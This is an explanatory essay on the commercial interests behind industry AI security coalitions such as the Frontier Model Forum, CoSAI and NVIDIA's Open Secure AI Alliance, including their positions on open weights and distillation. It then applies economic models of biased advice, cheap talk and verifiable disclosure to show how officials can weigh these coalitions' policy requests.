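# Commercial Self-Interest in Industry AI Security Coalitions and Their Policy Requests

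## What the coalitions are, how their members earn money and what they ask for

Since 2023, companies that develop AI models, make chips, run data centres and sell security software have formed several groups to work on AI security. The groups publish guidance, exchange warnings about threats and write software. They also tell governments which rules would make AI safer, and many of those rules would earn their members money. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, the founding statement of an alliance it launched on 27 July 2026, NVIDIA asks regulators to treat freely downloadable AI models as defensive assets. Anyone who runs such a model needs chips, which NVIDIA makes. Meserole (2026) is the executive director of a forum that six large AI companies pay for. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in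 June that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail without action against the copying of advanced models. Copying reduces what the developers of those models can charge. Either claim about security may be right, but the officials who hear them often lack the staff or data to check, and must decide how far to trust advice from companies that profit when governments take it.

### Basic terms

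A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private and sells access, usually by subscription or by charging for each request that a customer's software sends. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight", since a developer can publish weights but keep the training data and code private, though companies often use the two terms loosely. Supporters of open weights acknowledge a security drawback. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many shared software projects, grants in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that a developer no longer controls weights once it has released them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

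Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. A free model needs as much compute as an expensive model of the same design.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Meserole describes a "student" learning from a more powerful "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor can also distil another company's model by sending it many questions and training on the answers, which may break the seller's terms of service. Meserole calls the large-scale, unauthorised version "adversarial distillation" and argues that the student picks up the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards.

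An industry coalition is a group of companies that speaks, sets standards or shares information under one name. A policy ask is a specific request that a coalition or company makes to a government: for a law, a grant, a clarification of existing law, or a decision not to act. The term is broader than lobbying in the legal sense, because an organization that never lobbies can still make policy asks when a committee invites it to testify or an agency invites comments.

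### Kinds of coalition

In a technical standards consortium, companies write common specifications and guidance. These are voluntary at first, but they gain force if large buyers write them into contracts or legislators refer to them. Members of an information-sharing body use a confidential channel to warn one another about attacks and weaknesses. In a tool-building alliance, members contribute code and models that others can download and test. An advocacy letter is a text with a list of signatures. For example, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA signed the July 2026 open letter in favour of open-weight models.

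An official can infer something different from membership in each case. Signing a letter takes almost no effort and shows where a company stands on one question. Contributing code takes engineering time, and anyone can judge whether the code works, but a security vendor that contributes a scanning tool may not care about every sentence in the alliance's founding statement. Confidential threat reports may do more for security than either, but they are the hardest to audit because the value of sharing them depends on keeping them from outsiders.

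John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, that many new AI security initiatives are trying to establish industry standards before governments step in with laws. This is one practitioner's reading of their motives, and he offered no evidence for it in the article. Still, a group that asks governments for nothing can influence what they do by setting standards first.

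### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the joint announcement, which Google also published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders promised to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support applications in fields such as medicine and climate. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the forum now has six members.

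The Forum mainly shares information, but it also works on research and guidance. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as flaws in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Meserole also credits the Forum with allocating more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

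The Frontier Model Forum's structure ties it closely to its member companies. According to its *Our mission*, member fees fund it, representatives of the members make up its operating board, and it has the US tax status of a business league. According to its *Membership*, a firm that wants to join must, among other things, prove that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and provide financial support for at least three years. The first condition shuts out most security vendors and small developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists among the members' representatives Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's director of AI policy and governance. Companies employ people in such jobs to influence governments, which also makes them a natural choice for a body that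 deals with governments.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and its requests are mild in tone. Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a national AI plan. The reply that the Forum submitted in March, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), contained these asks:

- continued public investment in the science of measuring AI capabilities and risks, with a leading part for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency;
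- programmes through which government experts test models voluntarily submitted to them, before and after release;
- American leadership in international AI standards, and closer work with foreign bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Government experts know things about nuclear and biological weapons that no company knows, so the security case for letting them test models is good regardless of who makes it. The members' commercial interest is largely in keeping the testing voluntary, because they then get that expertise without the risk that a regulator blocks a release. But compulsory testing might also benefit them if smaller competitors found it harder to pass.

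Meserole's June 2026 testimony went further. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He also called for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to agencies. He said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures, and he named no bill, but in the passage about infrastructure he came close to making a demand about distillation. Congress already had a relevant bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced in April, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

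The same subject shows how a channel for sharing security information can serve a commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were by then using the Forum to exchange information on attempts by Chinese competitors to distil their models. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* treats this as a defence of pricing power. The labs have spent enormous sums betting that customers will pay for access, and distillation lets others train similar systems far more cheaply. That account is compatible with Meserole's point about missing safeguards, because copying can weaken both safeguards and prices.

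### The Coalition for Secure AI

Of the three coalitions, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) most resembles a technical standards consortium. It began on 18 July 2024 as part of OASIS, an established international standards body. The Coalition for Secure AI (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the founding "premier sponsors". Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz joined them as ordinary sponsors. OASIS Open (2024) said CoSAI would give practitioners and developers guidance and tools for building secure AI systems, in a field where advice was fragmented.

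Its first projects were narrow and technical. Members planned to write standards for the software supply chain of AI systems (the outside code and components that go into them), compile resources for measuring risk, and help defenders decide where AI would be useful to them. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* quotes Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, stressing at the launch that "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation". The article also reports that many participants already had their own security standards or were working on them. A company whose in-house practice becomes the common standard gains commercially by avoiding the cost of changing it, even when the practice is sound.

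Anyone may contribute to the work of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), but its *Mission and Scope* also offers sponsors representation on the governing board and the technical steering committee. CoSAI addressed its launch to engineers and did not centre it on a policy request like those the other two coalitions make.

Three CoSAI founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a more ambitious body by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report in The Information on the plan. The authority would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body, but dropped the idea when a draft executive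 order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their initial interest in federal oversight is some evidence against the suspicion that labs build private standards only to keep governments away.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 partners, including itself and the Linux Foundation, which took over as host in September. The alliance mainly builds tools, but it also advocates a position. Members contribute software for protecting AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and for finding and repairing vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's first contribution was NOOA, a framework that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that by 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, and Amazon, Microsoft, Okta and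 Palo Alto Networks had added tools. On that day the alliance also proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses, which would make it an information-sharing body as well.

NVIDIA argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, and cites the break-in that July at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face as proof. It asks policymakers to recognise open models and open security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions on open frontier systems, which it says would concentrate power in a few closed providers. It also wants governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators. The Linux Foundation adds that policymakers should not confuse legitimate techniques such as distillation with misappropriation, and should respond to demonstrated harms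 with targeted measures. On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance invites newcomers to help shape guidance for regulators.

NVIDIA's text is more moderate than a summary of its requests suggests. The company writes that the world needs both closed and open models, accepts that people can misuse open ones, and calls for safeguards and rigorous evaluation alongside openness. A ban on *blanket* restrictions would still allow narrow ones. But the founding statement doesn't describe any model that would be too dangerous to release, so an official cannot tell from it which narrow restrictions the members would accept.

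### Who belongs to what

Microsoft has belonged to all three coalitions since the alliance began, and Amazon now does too. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found both the Forum and CoSAI but did not join the alliance. Meta was the last Forum member to join CoSAI, becoming a premier sponsor in February 2026 (OASIS Open, 2026). NVIDIA, IBM and Cisco belong to CoSAI and the alliance but not to the Forum.

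Muncaster found no stated reason for the absence of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the alliance. It may reflect a commercial split between sellers of closed models and sellers of everything else. All three labs were, however, willing to work with NVIDIA on open security tools one month earlier. In June 2026 they were members of Akrites, alongside NVIDIA and Microsoft, when it started work on finding and fixing flaws in widely used open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The alliance says that it builds on Akrites, but it also takes a public position on open models. This difference fits the commercial explanation without proving it, since the labs might reject the position on its merits or prefer not to join a group that a supplier had started.

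The requests of the Forum's director and the alliance's host conflict most over distillation. Meserole wants action against it, while the Linux Foundation warns against sweeping action. Both accept that distillation has legitimate uses, so they disagree mainly about what a law should prohibit and whether restricting too much or too little is worse. LawAI questions the assumption, made in much of the discussion, that distillation is a form of theft. Microsoft and Amazon fund or support both groups, and their sources of income help explain why.

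### How the members earn money

| Type of member | Examples | What brings in revenue | Rules that would tend to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | NVIDIA, Intel | Sales of chips and of the equipment and software around them | Rules that keep models cheap and widely used; few limits on who may buy chips |
| Cloud provider | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Rented compute and storage; fees on models that it hosts | Rules that increase AI use of any kind; security requirements that large data centres meet most easily |
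| Closed-model lab | OpenAI, Anthropic | Subscriptions and charges for each use of a model | Limits on distillation; duties that open-model developers find hard to meet |
| Open-model developer | Mistral, Reflection AI | Hosting, support and custom work around weights that it gives away | Freedom to publish weights and to distil; public purchasing that favours open systems |
| Security vendor | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Subscriptions to products that detect and block attacks | Duties to monitor, audit and report, whichever kind of model a customer uses |
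| Venture investor | Andreessen Horowitz | Profit on selling stakes in start-ups | Low compliance costs for young companies; cheap access to the models they build on |

The interests in the last column are predicted from the business model alone. A company may ask for something else because it fears for its reputation, expects a worse rule otherwise, or believes in the cause. The table includes investors because they also write to governments and own parts of coalition members, even where they do not join coalitions themselves.

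Large firms appear in several rows. Google sells access to closed models, publishes smaller open-weight ones, rents out data centres and designs its own chips. Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to customers who run open models, but Microsoft has also invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. A limit on distillation could protect one of these investments while reducing cloud sales. Such a company may join two coalitions with opposing requests as a hedge, or only because different departments with different budgets joined each one. NVIDIA also publishes open models, but its position is simpler because it makes its money from chips.

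### Three ways a rule can pay

Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises sales of the other, as cheaper printers raise sales of ink. Compute and AI models are complements because nobody can use a model without compute.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each unit of AI work requires one unit of compute and one use of a model, and that customers buy

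Q = 100 − (m + c)

units, where m is the model fee and c is the price of compute. Compute costs 30 throughout. At first the only good model is closed and its developer charges 40. Then an open-weight model of equal quality appears, and competition among the firms that host it pushes the fee down to 5.

| | Model fee 40 | Model fee 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total price per unit | 70 | 35 |
| Units sold | 30 | 65 |
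| Compute revenue | 900 | 1,950 |
| Model revenue | 1,200 | 325 |

The chipmaker more than doubles its revenue without changing its product or price. Customers' total spending rises only from 2,100 to 2,275, so most of the chipmaker's gain is money that used to go to the model developer. A chipmaker in this position would benefit from giving models away and opposing any rule that kept them expensive.

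Customers gain as well. Economists measure this benefit as the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Under this demand curve, it equals half the square of the units sold, and it rises from 450 to about 2,112. The chip seller can take back some of that gain by raising its price. With the model fee at 40, a compute price of 30 brings in the most revenue, but with the fee at 5 the best price is 47.5, which yields about 2,256. Even then, customers pay 52.5 in total instead of 70. A request can therefore be thoroughly self-interested and still leave the public better off, at least before counting the security risks, which the example leaves out.

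The result depends on customers responding to price. If they bought 30 units at any price, free models would add nothing to compute revenue. The gain goes to compute sellers as a group, so a given chipmaker profits only if the new users choose its chips. The Linux Foundation openly makes a similar argument, writing that open weights extend rivalry "beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". Taken literally, more rivalry in chips would hurt NVIDIA, the leading chipmaker. Under the complement argument, NVIDIA would still support open models, provided that the market grows by more than competitors take from NVIDIA.

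A rule can also benefit a firm by burdening its competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if it increases its competitors' costs enough. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its price. The firm profits if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Unlike a price war, this does not require the firm to lose money first or drive anyone out of business.

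The invented market can illustrate this too. Suppose the fee starts at 5, and a licensing rule then adds 25 per unit to the cost of supplying the open model and 3 per unit to the cost of supplying the closed one. Suppliers of the open model now have to charge 30. The closed lab can charge just under that and take the sales, which fall to 40 units. It collects nearly 1,200, pays 120 to comply and keeps about 1,080. Before the rule, all the model suppliers together took in 325. The lab could truthfully complain about the expense of the rule and still be far better off with it. The chipmaker would fight the rule, even though it does not apply to chips, because compute revenue drops from 1,950 to 1,200.

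Limits on distillation raise rivals' costs, because a rival that cannot learn from a lab's outputs has to find a more expensive way to train. A certification scheme such as the planned Standards Authority might also raise them, depending on whether developers of open models would have to comply. Stan notes that nobody has yet set out the authority's enforcement powers. Companies that favor open models could also seek rules that raise their rivals' costs. A rule that agencies buy only models whose weights they can inspect would burden closed labs heavily and profit firms that host open models, though the alliance's founding statement contains no such request.

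*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) described a third way, in which the firm that profits finds allies who do not. Its example was the ban on Sunday sales of alcohol in parts of the United States. Baptists campaigned for the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could satisfy both groups while giving only the Baptists' reasons in public.

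The campaign for open weights brings together researchers who want to study models, small companies that don't want to depend on one supplier, and a chipmaker that sells more chips when weights are open. The campaign against distillation brings together people who fear that copied models will lack safeguards and labs that don't want to compete with cheap copies. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were different people, but a lab's safety researcher may sincerely fear something that its sales department merely finds inconvenient, and both work for the same coalition member. This makes an official's work harder, because it will often be impossible to sort the signatories into believers and profiteers. Sorting them wouldn't show whether a policy is justified anyway, since the harm alcohol did on Sundays didn't depend on who profited from the ban.

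### Regulatory capture

When requests like these succeed, critics speak of regulatory capture, meaning that regulation has shifted away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), add that the shift must be consistent or repeated, and that the industry must cause it intentionally through its own actions. Their definition excludes a single concession, as well as a rule that happens to help an industry that never sought it.

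In the same volume, Carpenter warns against inferring capture merely because a rule matches what a firm wanted. Someone who alleges capture ought to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry acted to cause the move. His earlier *Protection without Capture* (2004) gives a theoretical reason for this caution. It models an agency that approves new products, such as medicines, and learns about them as it goes. Established firms and early entrants can have advantages in this model even though the agency has no wish to favour producers, so an observer who saw only the pattern of approvals could easily mistake it for capture.

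In an April 2026 memorandum on distillation, the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, according to LawAI. The warning clearly suited the closed-model labs, but the administration was competing with China over technology and had its own motive to issue it. It might have done so even if no lab had raised the matter. To call the memorandum regulatory capture, a critic would have to find out what the labs requested, what officials changed in response, and what a government indifferent to the labs' revenue would have done with the same evidence about the risk.

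## Economic models of advice from a party that profits

In economic models of advice, a listener is right to ignore an adviser with different interests only under fairly narrow conditions. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly through models in which the adviser knows something the listener doesn't and the two want different things. An official is in the listener's position when they cannot check a coalition's claim, and could easily dismiss it on the grounds that the coalition would have made the same claim anyway.

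### The argument from motive

A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course gives the example of a job applicant who tells an employer that they are good at their work. Strong and weak applicants both want the job and both say this, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

By this argument, a coalition that earns more if officials believe a claim will make that claim whether or not it is true. Because officials would hear the claim in either case, hearing it gives them no evidence that it is true.

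The argument's starting point is often true and its last step is sound, but the inference between them is weak. It requires the coalition to be exactly as likely to make the claim when it is false as when it is true. Most companies face some restraint. Their engineers may refuse to endorse a false claim, a competitor may expose it, and knowingly lying to a congressional committee is a crime in the United States. If any of these makes the coalition even slightly less likely to make the claim when it is false, the statement carries some information.

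The argument also supports a weaker conclusion than critics tend to want. If it succeeds, the official should keep the belief she held before the coalition spoke, but she has no reason to think the claim false. NVIDIA's chip sales may explain why it tells regulators that defenders need models they can inspect, but whether that is true depends on how defenders work and what attacks they face. To treat the motive as disproof, a critic would have to show that companies make such claims more often when the claims are false.

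Probability theory gives a rule for how far a statement should move a listener. It works with odds, so that a belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose a coalition makes a profitable claim 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false. It makes another claim, which would cost its members money, 30% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it is false. The official initially gives each claim a 50% chance of being true.

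| | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the coalition says it | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable claim | 1.19 | 54% | 20% |
| Statement against interest | 10 | 91% | 42% |

Hearing the coalition make a claim it profits from barely changes the official's view, roughly as the critic expected, but her view would change a lot if the coalition didn't make it. For example, if an alliance of chip and cloud companies stopped telling governments that open models help defenders, officials should want to know why.

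Extra signatures add little when they have a common origin. The official's confidence in the profitable claim would rise from 50% to about 85% if ten companies endorsed it after each judging it independently, but only to about 54% if they all signed a text written by their main supplier, because that is closer to a single statement.

### Why a biased adviser can be worth hearing

*The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) presents a theory of political advice in which a biased source can serve a rational decision maker better than a neutral one. In an example with invented numbers, an official is 80% sure that releasing a certain kind of model is safe, and would restrict it only if her confidence fell below 30%. A neutral adviser, who is right three times in four, warns her that it is unsafe. Her confidence falls only to 57%, so she does not restrict the model. Because nothing this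 adviser says can change her decision, the advice is useless to her.

Now suppose she asks a company that profits from open models. It would warn her 1% of the time if release were safe and 30% of the time if it were not. If it warns her, her confidence that release is safe falls to about 12% and she restricts the model. The company keeps quiet about most of the real dangers, but its rare warnings are the only ones strong enough to change her decision. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a mistake they would have to answer for.

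Calvert concluded that, under reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should seek out sources that share her leanings, even if they are no cheaper or better than others. This assumes that she wants the right answer. An official may instead want cover for a decision she has already made, and she would choose the same sympathetic adviser. An observer who knows only whom she consulted cannot tell which of the two she wanted.

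A statement also deserves a ratio like 10 only if the speaker stands to lose something by making it. The Linux Foundation gives up very little by admitting that developers lose control of weights once they release them, since everyone in the field already knows this. NVIDIA would give up sales if it named a class of open models that was too dangerous to release. A lab can profit from rules that burden it, as the closed lab did in the earlier invented market, where the licensing rule raised both its costs and its profits. A request for such rules may therefore seem to be against a lab's interest when it is not. Officials have to consider what the speaker would lose on balance if they acted on the statement.

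Small concessions can also be a sales technique. In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda studied why a biased expert would volunteer unfavourable facts to a decision maker who doesn't know the expert's preferences. One reason is that honest experts mention weaknesses, so a biased expert who mentions none reveals their bias. Because a biased expert can make a few harmless admissions just to seem honest, these deserve much less weight than an admission that damages the expert's own interests.

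### How much a free statement can convey

Most of what coalitions tell governments costs nothing to say, and officials can't immediately verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much of it a listener can believe when the adviser's interests are close to the listener's but not identical.

In a simple model, a lab advises an official on how strictly to regulate distillation, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 1 (a complete ban). The strictness that would best serve the public is θ. The lab knows θ, but the official knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After hearing the lab's advice, she chooses a strictness a. Her loss is (a − θ)², so she wants to match θ. The lab's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants a rule stricter than θ by b, its bias. Both sides know b, and the official cannot commit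 in advance to how she will respond to the advice.

The official can't take an exact report of θ at face value, because she can foresee that the lab would sometimes gain by exaggerating. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example in which θ can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and the bias is 3/16. If the official believed every report, a lab that knew θ was 0 would report 1/4, because the resulting rule would be only 1/16 from the lab's ideal, while an honest report would lead to a rule 3/16 away.

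Vaguer reports can still be credible. Suppose the lab tells her only which of several intervals contains θ, and she sets the rule at the midpoint of that interval. The lab has no reason to lie if it is indifferent between the two neighboring midpoints whenever θ is on the boundary between two intervals. Its ideal rule is then b above the boundary, so indifference requires that point to be halfway between the midpoints. Each interval must therefore be 4b longer than the one below it.

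If the lowest interval has length L and there are N intervals, the lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They must add up to 1:

N × L + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since L has to be positive, N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. Dean (2017) derives an equivalent limit in *Cheap Talk*. With b = 1/20, at most three intervals are possible, because 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 when N = 3 and 1.2 when N = 4. The three intervals have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, so the boundaries fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. The lab can in effect tell the official "almost nothing", "something moderate" or "a lot", and she responds with 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

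| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Reduction in the official's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Once the bias reaches a quarter of the range, the lab cannot convey information with even two distinct messages, because the lower interval would shrink to nothing. The official then does best to ignore the lab, and the critic of coalitions is right. Below that level, a biased adviser can be useful. With a bias of 0.05, free and unverifiable advice removes about four-fifths of the official's error.

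The intervals are narrowest at the end of the scale that the lab likes least. A lab that favours strict rules is therefore precise when it says that little regulation is needed, and vague when it calls for a lot. The lab doesn't gain from this vagueness. The official allows for the lab's bias, so the average rule is no stricter than if she had known θ, and her errors hurt them both. Wolitzky notes that both therefore prefer the most informative equilibrium.

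How much the official can learn from the lab depends on how large the lab's bias is compared with her own uncertainty. If her staff have already narrowed θ to between 0.4 and 0.6, a bias of 0.05 is a quarter of the remaining range, and the lab can tell her nothing more. Advice from an interested party is most useful to the officials who know least, who are also the least able to judge how biased the adviser is.

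The table shows the most that an adviser can convey, and actual communication may convey less. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the official ignores every message and the lab has no reason to choose its words carefully. Dean adds that the words are arbitrary, and that the adviser could use the names of football teams if both sides understood the code. New staff who don't know how a coalition usually talks may misread its routine use of "urgent". The theorem behind these results still holds. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*.

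Coalitions break the assumption that both sides know b. Microsoft has money on both sides of the dispute over distillation, so even a well-informed official might struggle to say which way it leans. According to *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007), Morgan and Stocken (2003) found that when an adviser's bias is unknown, an unbiased adviser can fully reveal the truth if it lies far enough towards the low end, away from the suspected bias. At the high end, an unbiased adviser sounds the same as a biased one. A lab's safety researcher who sincerely thinks that strict rules are necessary has this problem, because the sales department would use the same words.

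### Advisers who always want the same thing

In Crawford and Sobel's model, what the adviser wants depends on the facts. The lab wants stricter rules than the official does, but it still wants lax ones when the risk is small. The argument from motive usually assumes a simpler adviser, who wants the same decision whatever the facts are. Wolitzky confirms that free statements convey no information when the official can only choose yes or no and the adviser always wants yes.

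This no longer holds with more than two options. Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) describes a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one good and one bad. The lawmaker initially considers each equally likely to be the good one. The think tank knows which is good but cares only about what the lawmaker does. It gets 2 if the lawmaker passes reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker passes reform 1, and nothing if the law stays as it is. The lawmaker knows these payoffs and will pass a reform only if at least 75% sure that it is the good one.

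A think tank whose every recommendation was believed would always recommend reform 2, and the lawmaker would learn nothing. But suppose it behaves differently:

- When reform 2 is good, it always recommends reform 2.
- When reform 1 is good, it recommends reform 1 two times in three and reform 2 otherwise.

A recommendation of reform 1 is now proof that reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker passes it. A recommendation of reform 2 leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure and therefore undecided, so passing it half the time is as good as any other response. The think tank gets 1 for certain by recommending reform 1 and an even chance of 2 by recommending reform 2. These are worth the same on average, so it has no reason to deviate. The lawmaker has learned something even though the adviser's motive is fixed and well known. Lipnowski and Ravid attribute this to the adviser making its self-serving message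 less informative.

Wolitzky teaches a simpler example, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, wants to sell one of them, and knows how much each is worth to the buyer. The buyer shouldn't believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller earns the same from either. If the value of each good and the value of the buyer's alternative use for the money are all spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the buyer better off too.

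The argument from motive discredits claims like the one by NVIDIA's alliance that shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators all deserve funding. A ranking of the three by the alliance could still be useful if the members would profit about equally from each. Wolitzky warns that this sort of honesty may be fragile, because an adviser who is indifferent between options will follow any small preference that arises. If one member sells simulators, the ranking may reflect only that member's interest in selling them.

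### Evidence that the listener can check

Cheap talk is the worst case for an official. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik contrasts it with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they present. Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, in the same year, developed these models and reached a conclusion much more favourable to the listener.

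Suppose that testers can verify how many attacks out of 100 a security product blocks. Each vendor knows its own score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A vendor may stay silent but can't publish a false score. If buyers assume that silent vendors average 50, every vendor above 50 will publish. The remaining silent vendors then average 25, so every vendor above 25 will publish too. This continues until all but the worst vendors have published, so buyers are right to assume that a silent vendor has the lowest score. Sceptical buyers can therefore learn every vendor's score, even though the vendors care only about sales.

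The result depends on buyers knowing that each vendor has a score, because silence counts against a speaker to the extent that the listener is sure the speaker had something to show. If there is an even chance that a vendor never ran the test, silence lowers the buyers' estimate only from 50 to about 41. If nine in ten vendors have run it, the estimate falls to about 24.

Officials can apply this reasoning to parts of the dispute about distillation. A lab that accuses a competitor of copying its model presumably has records of the suspicious queries, and anyone with access to a copied model can test whether its safeguards are weaker. If the lab won't let even a government expert see the records in confidence, an official should give the accusation less credence. She should discount it less if the lab has a good reason for secrecy, such as that the records would show attackers how it detects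 them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange threat reports under an agreement that relies on confidentiality, so an official can infer less from their public silence than from a vendor's silence about a test score.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed a speaker who decides alone what to reveal, whereas the members of a coalition have to agree first. Aköz and Samsonov (2025) model a group that bargains over what information a decision maker will get, and they allow for different outcomes if the bargaining fails. For example, opposition parties that can't coordinate may run separate campaigns in which they attack each other as well as the government. Companies in a coalition might reveal one another's weaknesses if they spoke separately. An official who reads only the common statement therefore can't tell whether the members had nothing more to reveal or couldn't agree to reveal more.

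Kartik studied the case between free talk and verifiable evidence, in which speakers can lie but face some penalty for it. Many statements to governments fit this description. An executive who tells a committee that an attack took place risks prosecution if it did not, but risks very little by predicting that security efforts "will fail" without a certain policy, because nobody can prove that a forecast was a lie. Specific statements about the past therefore deserve more weight than predictions, even when the same person makes both in the same hearing.

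### Advisers with opposed interests

Courts set one interested party against another and expect the truth to come out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works if the parties can withhold facts but not invent them. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed listener may not need competition between the parties, because such a listener is suspicious of silence. An unsophisticated listener needs help, and competition alone is not generally enough. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the point, disclosure depends on the parties' interests, and all the facts come out if, for every possible state of the facts, some party wants the listener to know it.

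Closed labs and chipmakers meet this condition on some questions. If copied models were as safe as the originals, companies that host open models would want Congress to know, and if they were much more dangerous, the labs would. But suppose hospitals and power companies should use far less AI of either kind until it is more secure. Labs, chipmakers and cloud providers all earn more when customers use more AI, and security vendors earn more when there is more of it to protect. No company in either camp would gain from proving this, so an official who heard only from them might never learn it.

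Competition between experts can also help when their advice can't be verified. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) extended the cheap talk model to a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they are biased in opposite directions, but never better than consulting the right one alone if they are biased in the same direction. Even with opposite biases, a single round of advice doesn't reveal everything the experts know, but an extended debate in which they can rebut each other may.

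The reason is that when one lab overstates the danger of distillation, a second lab gains by agreeing, whereas a company that hosts open models gains by contradicting it. The company's contradiction alone proves little, since it might dispute a true statement too. Agreement between a lab and this company is stronger evidence, because at least one of them is then saying something it would rather the official did not believe. The Linux Foundation and the Forum's director agree that distillation has legitimate uses, but labs distil their own models, so the labs' side lost nothing by conceding this.

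On this account, an alliance of 120 members who lean the same way can tell an official no more than its best-informed and least biased member could, so the length of its membership list matters little. How far the signatories of the July 2026 letter lean the same way depends on how each of them earns money. Unlike Krishna and Morgan's experts, coalitions like the Forum and the alliance have members in common. When Microsoft and Amazon support both sides, each side has a reason to soften its rebuttals, and the official may hear weaker ones than the model assumes.

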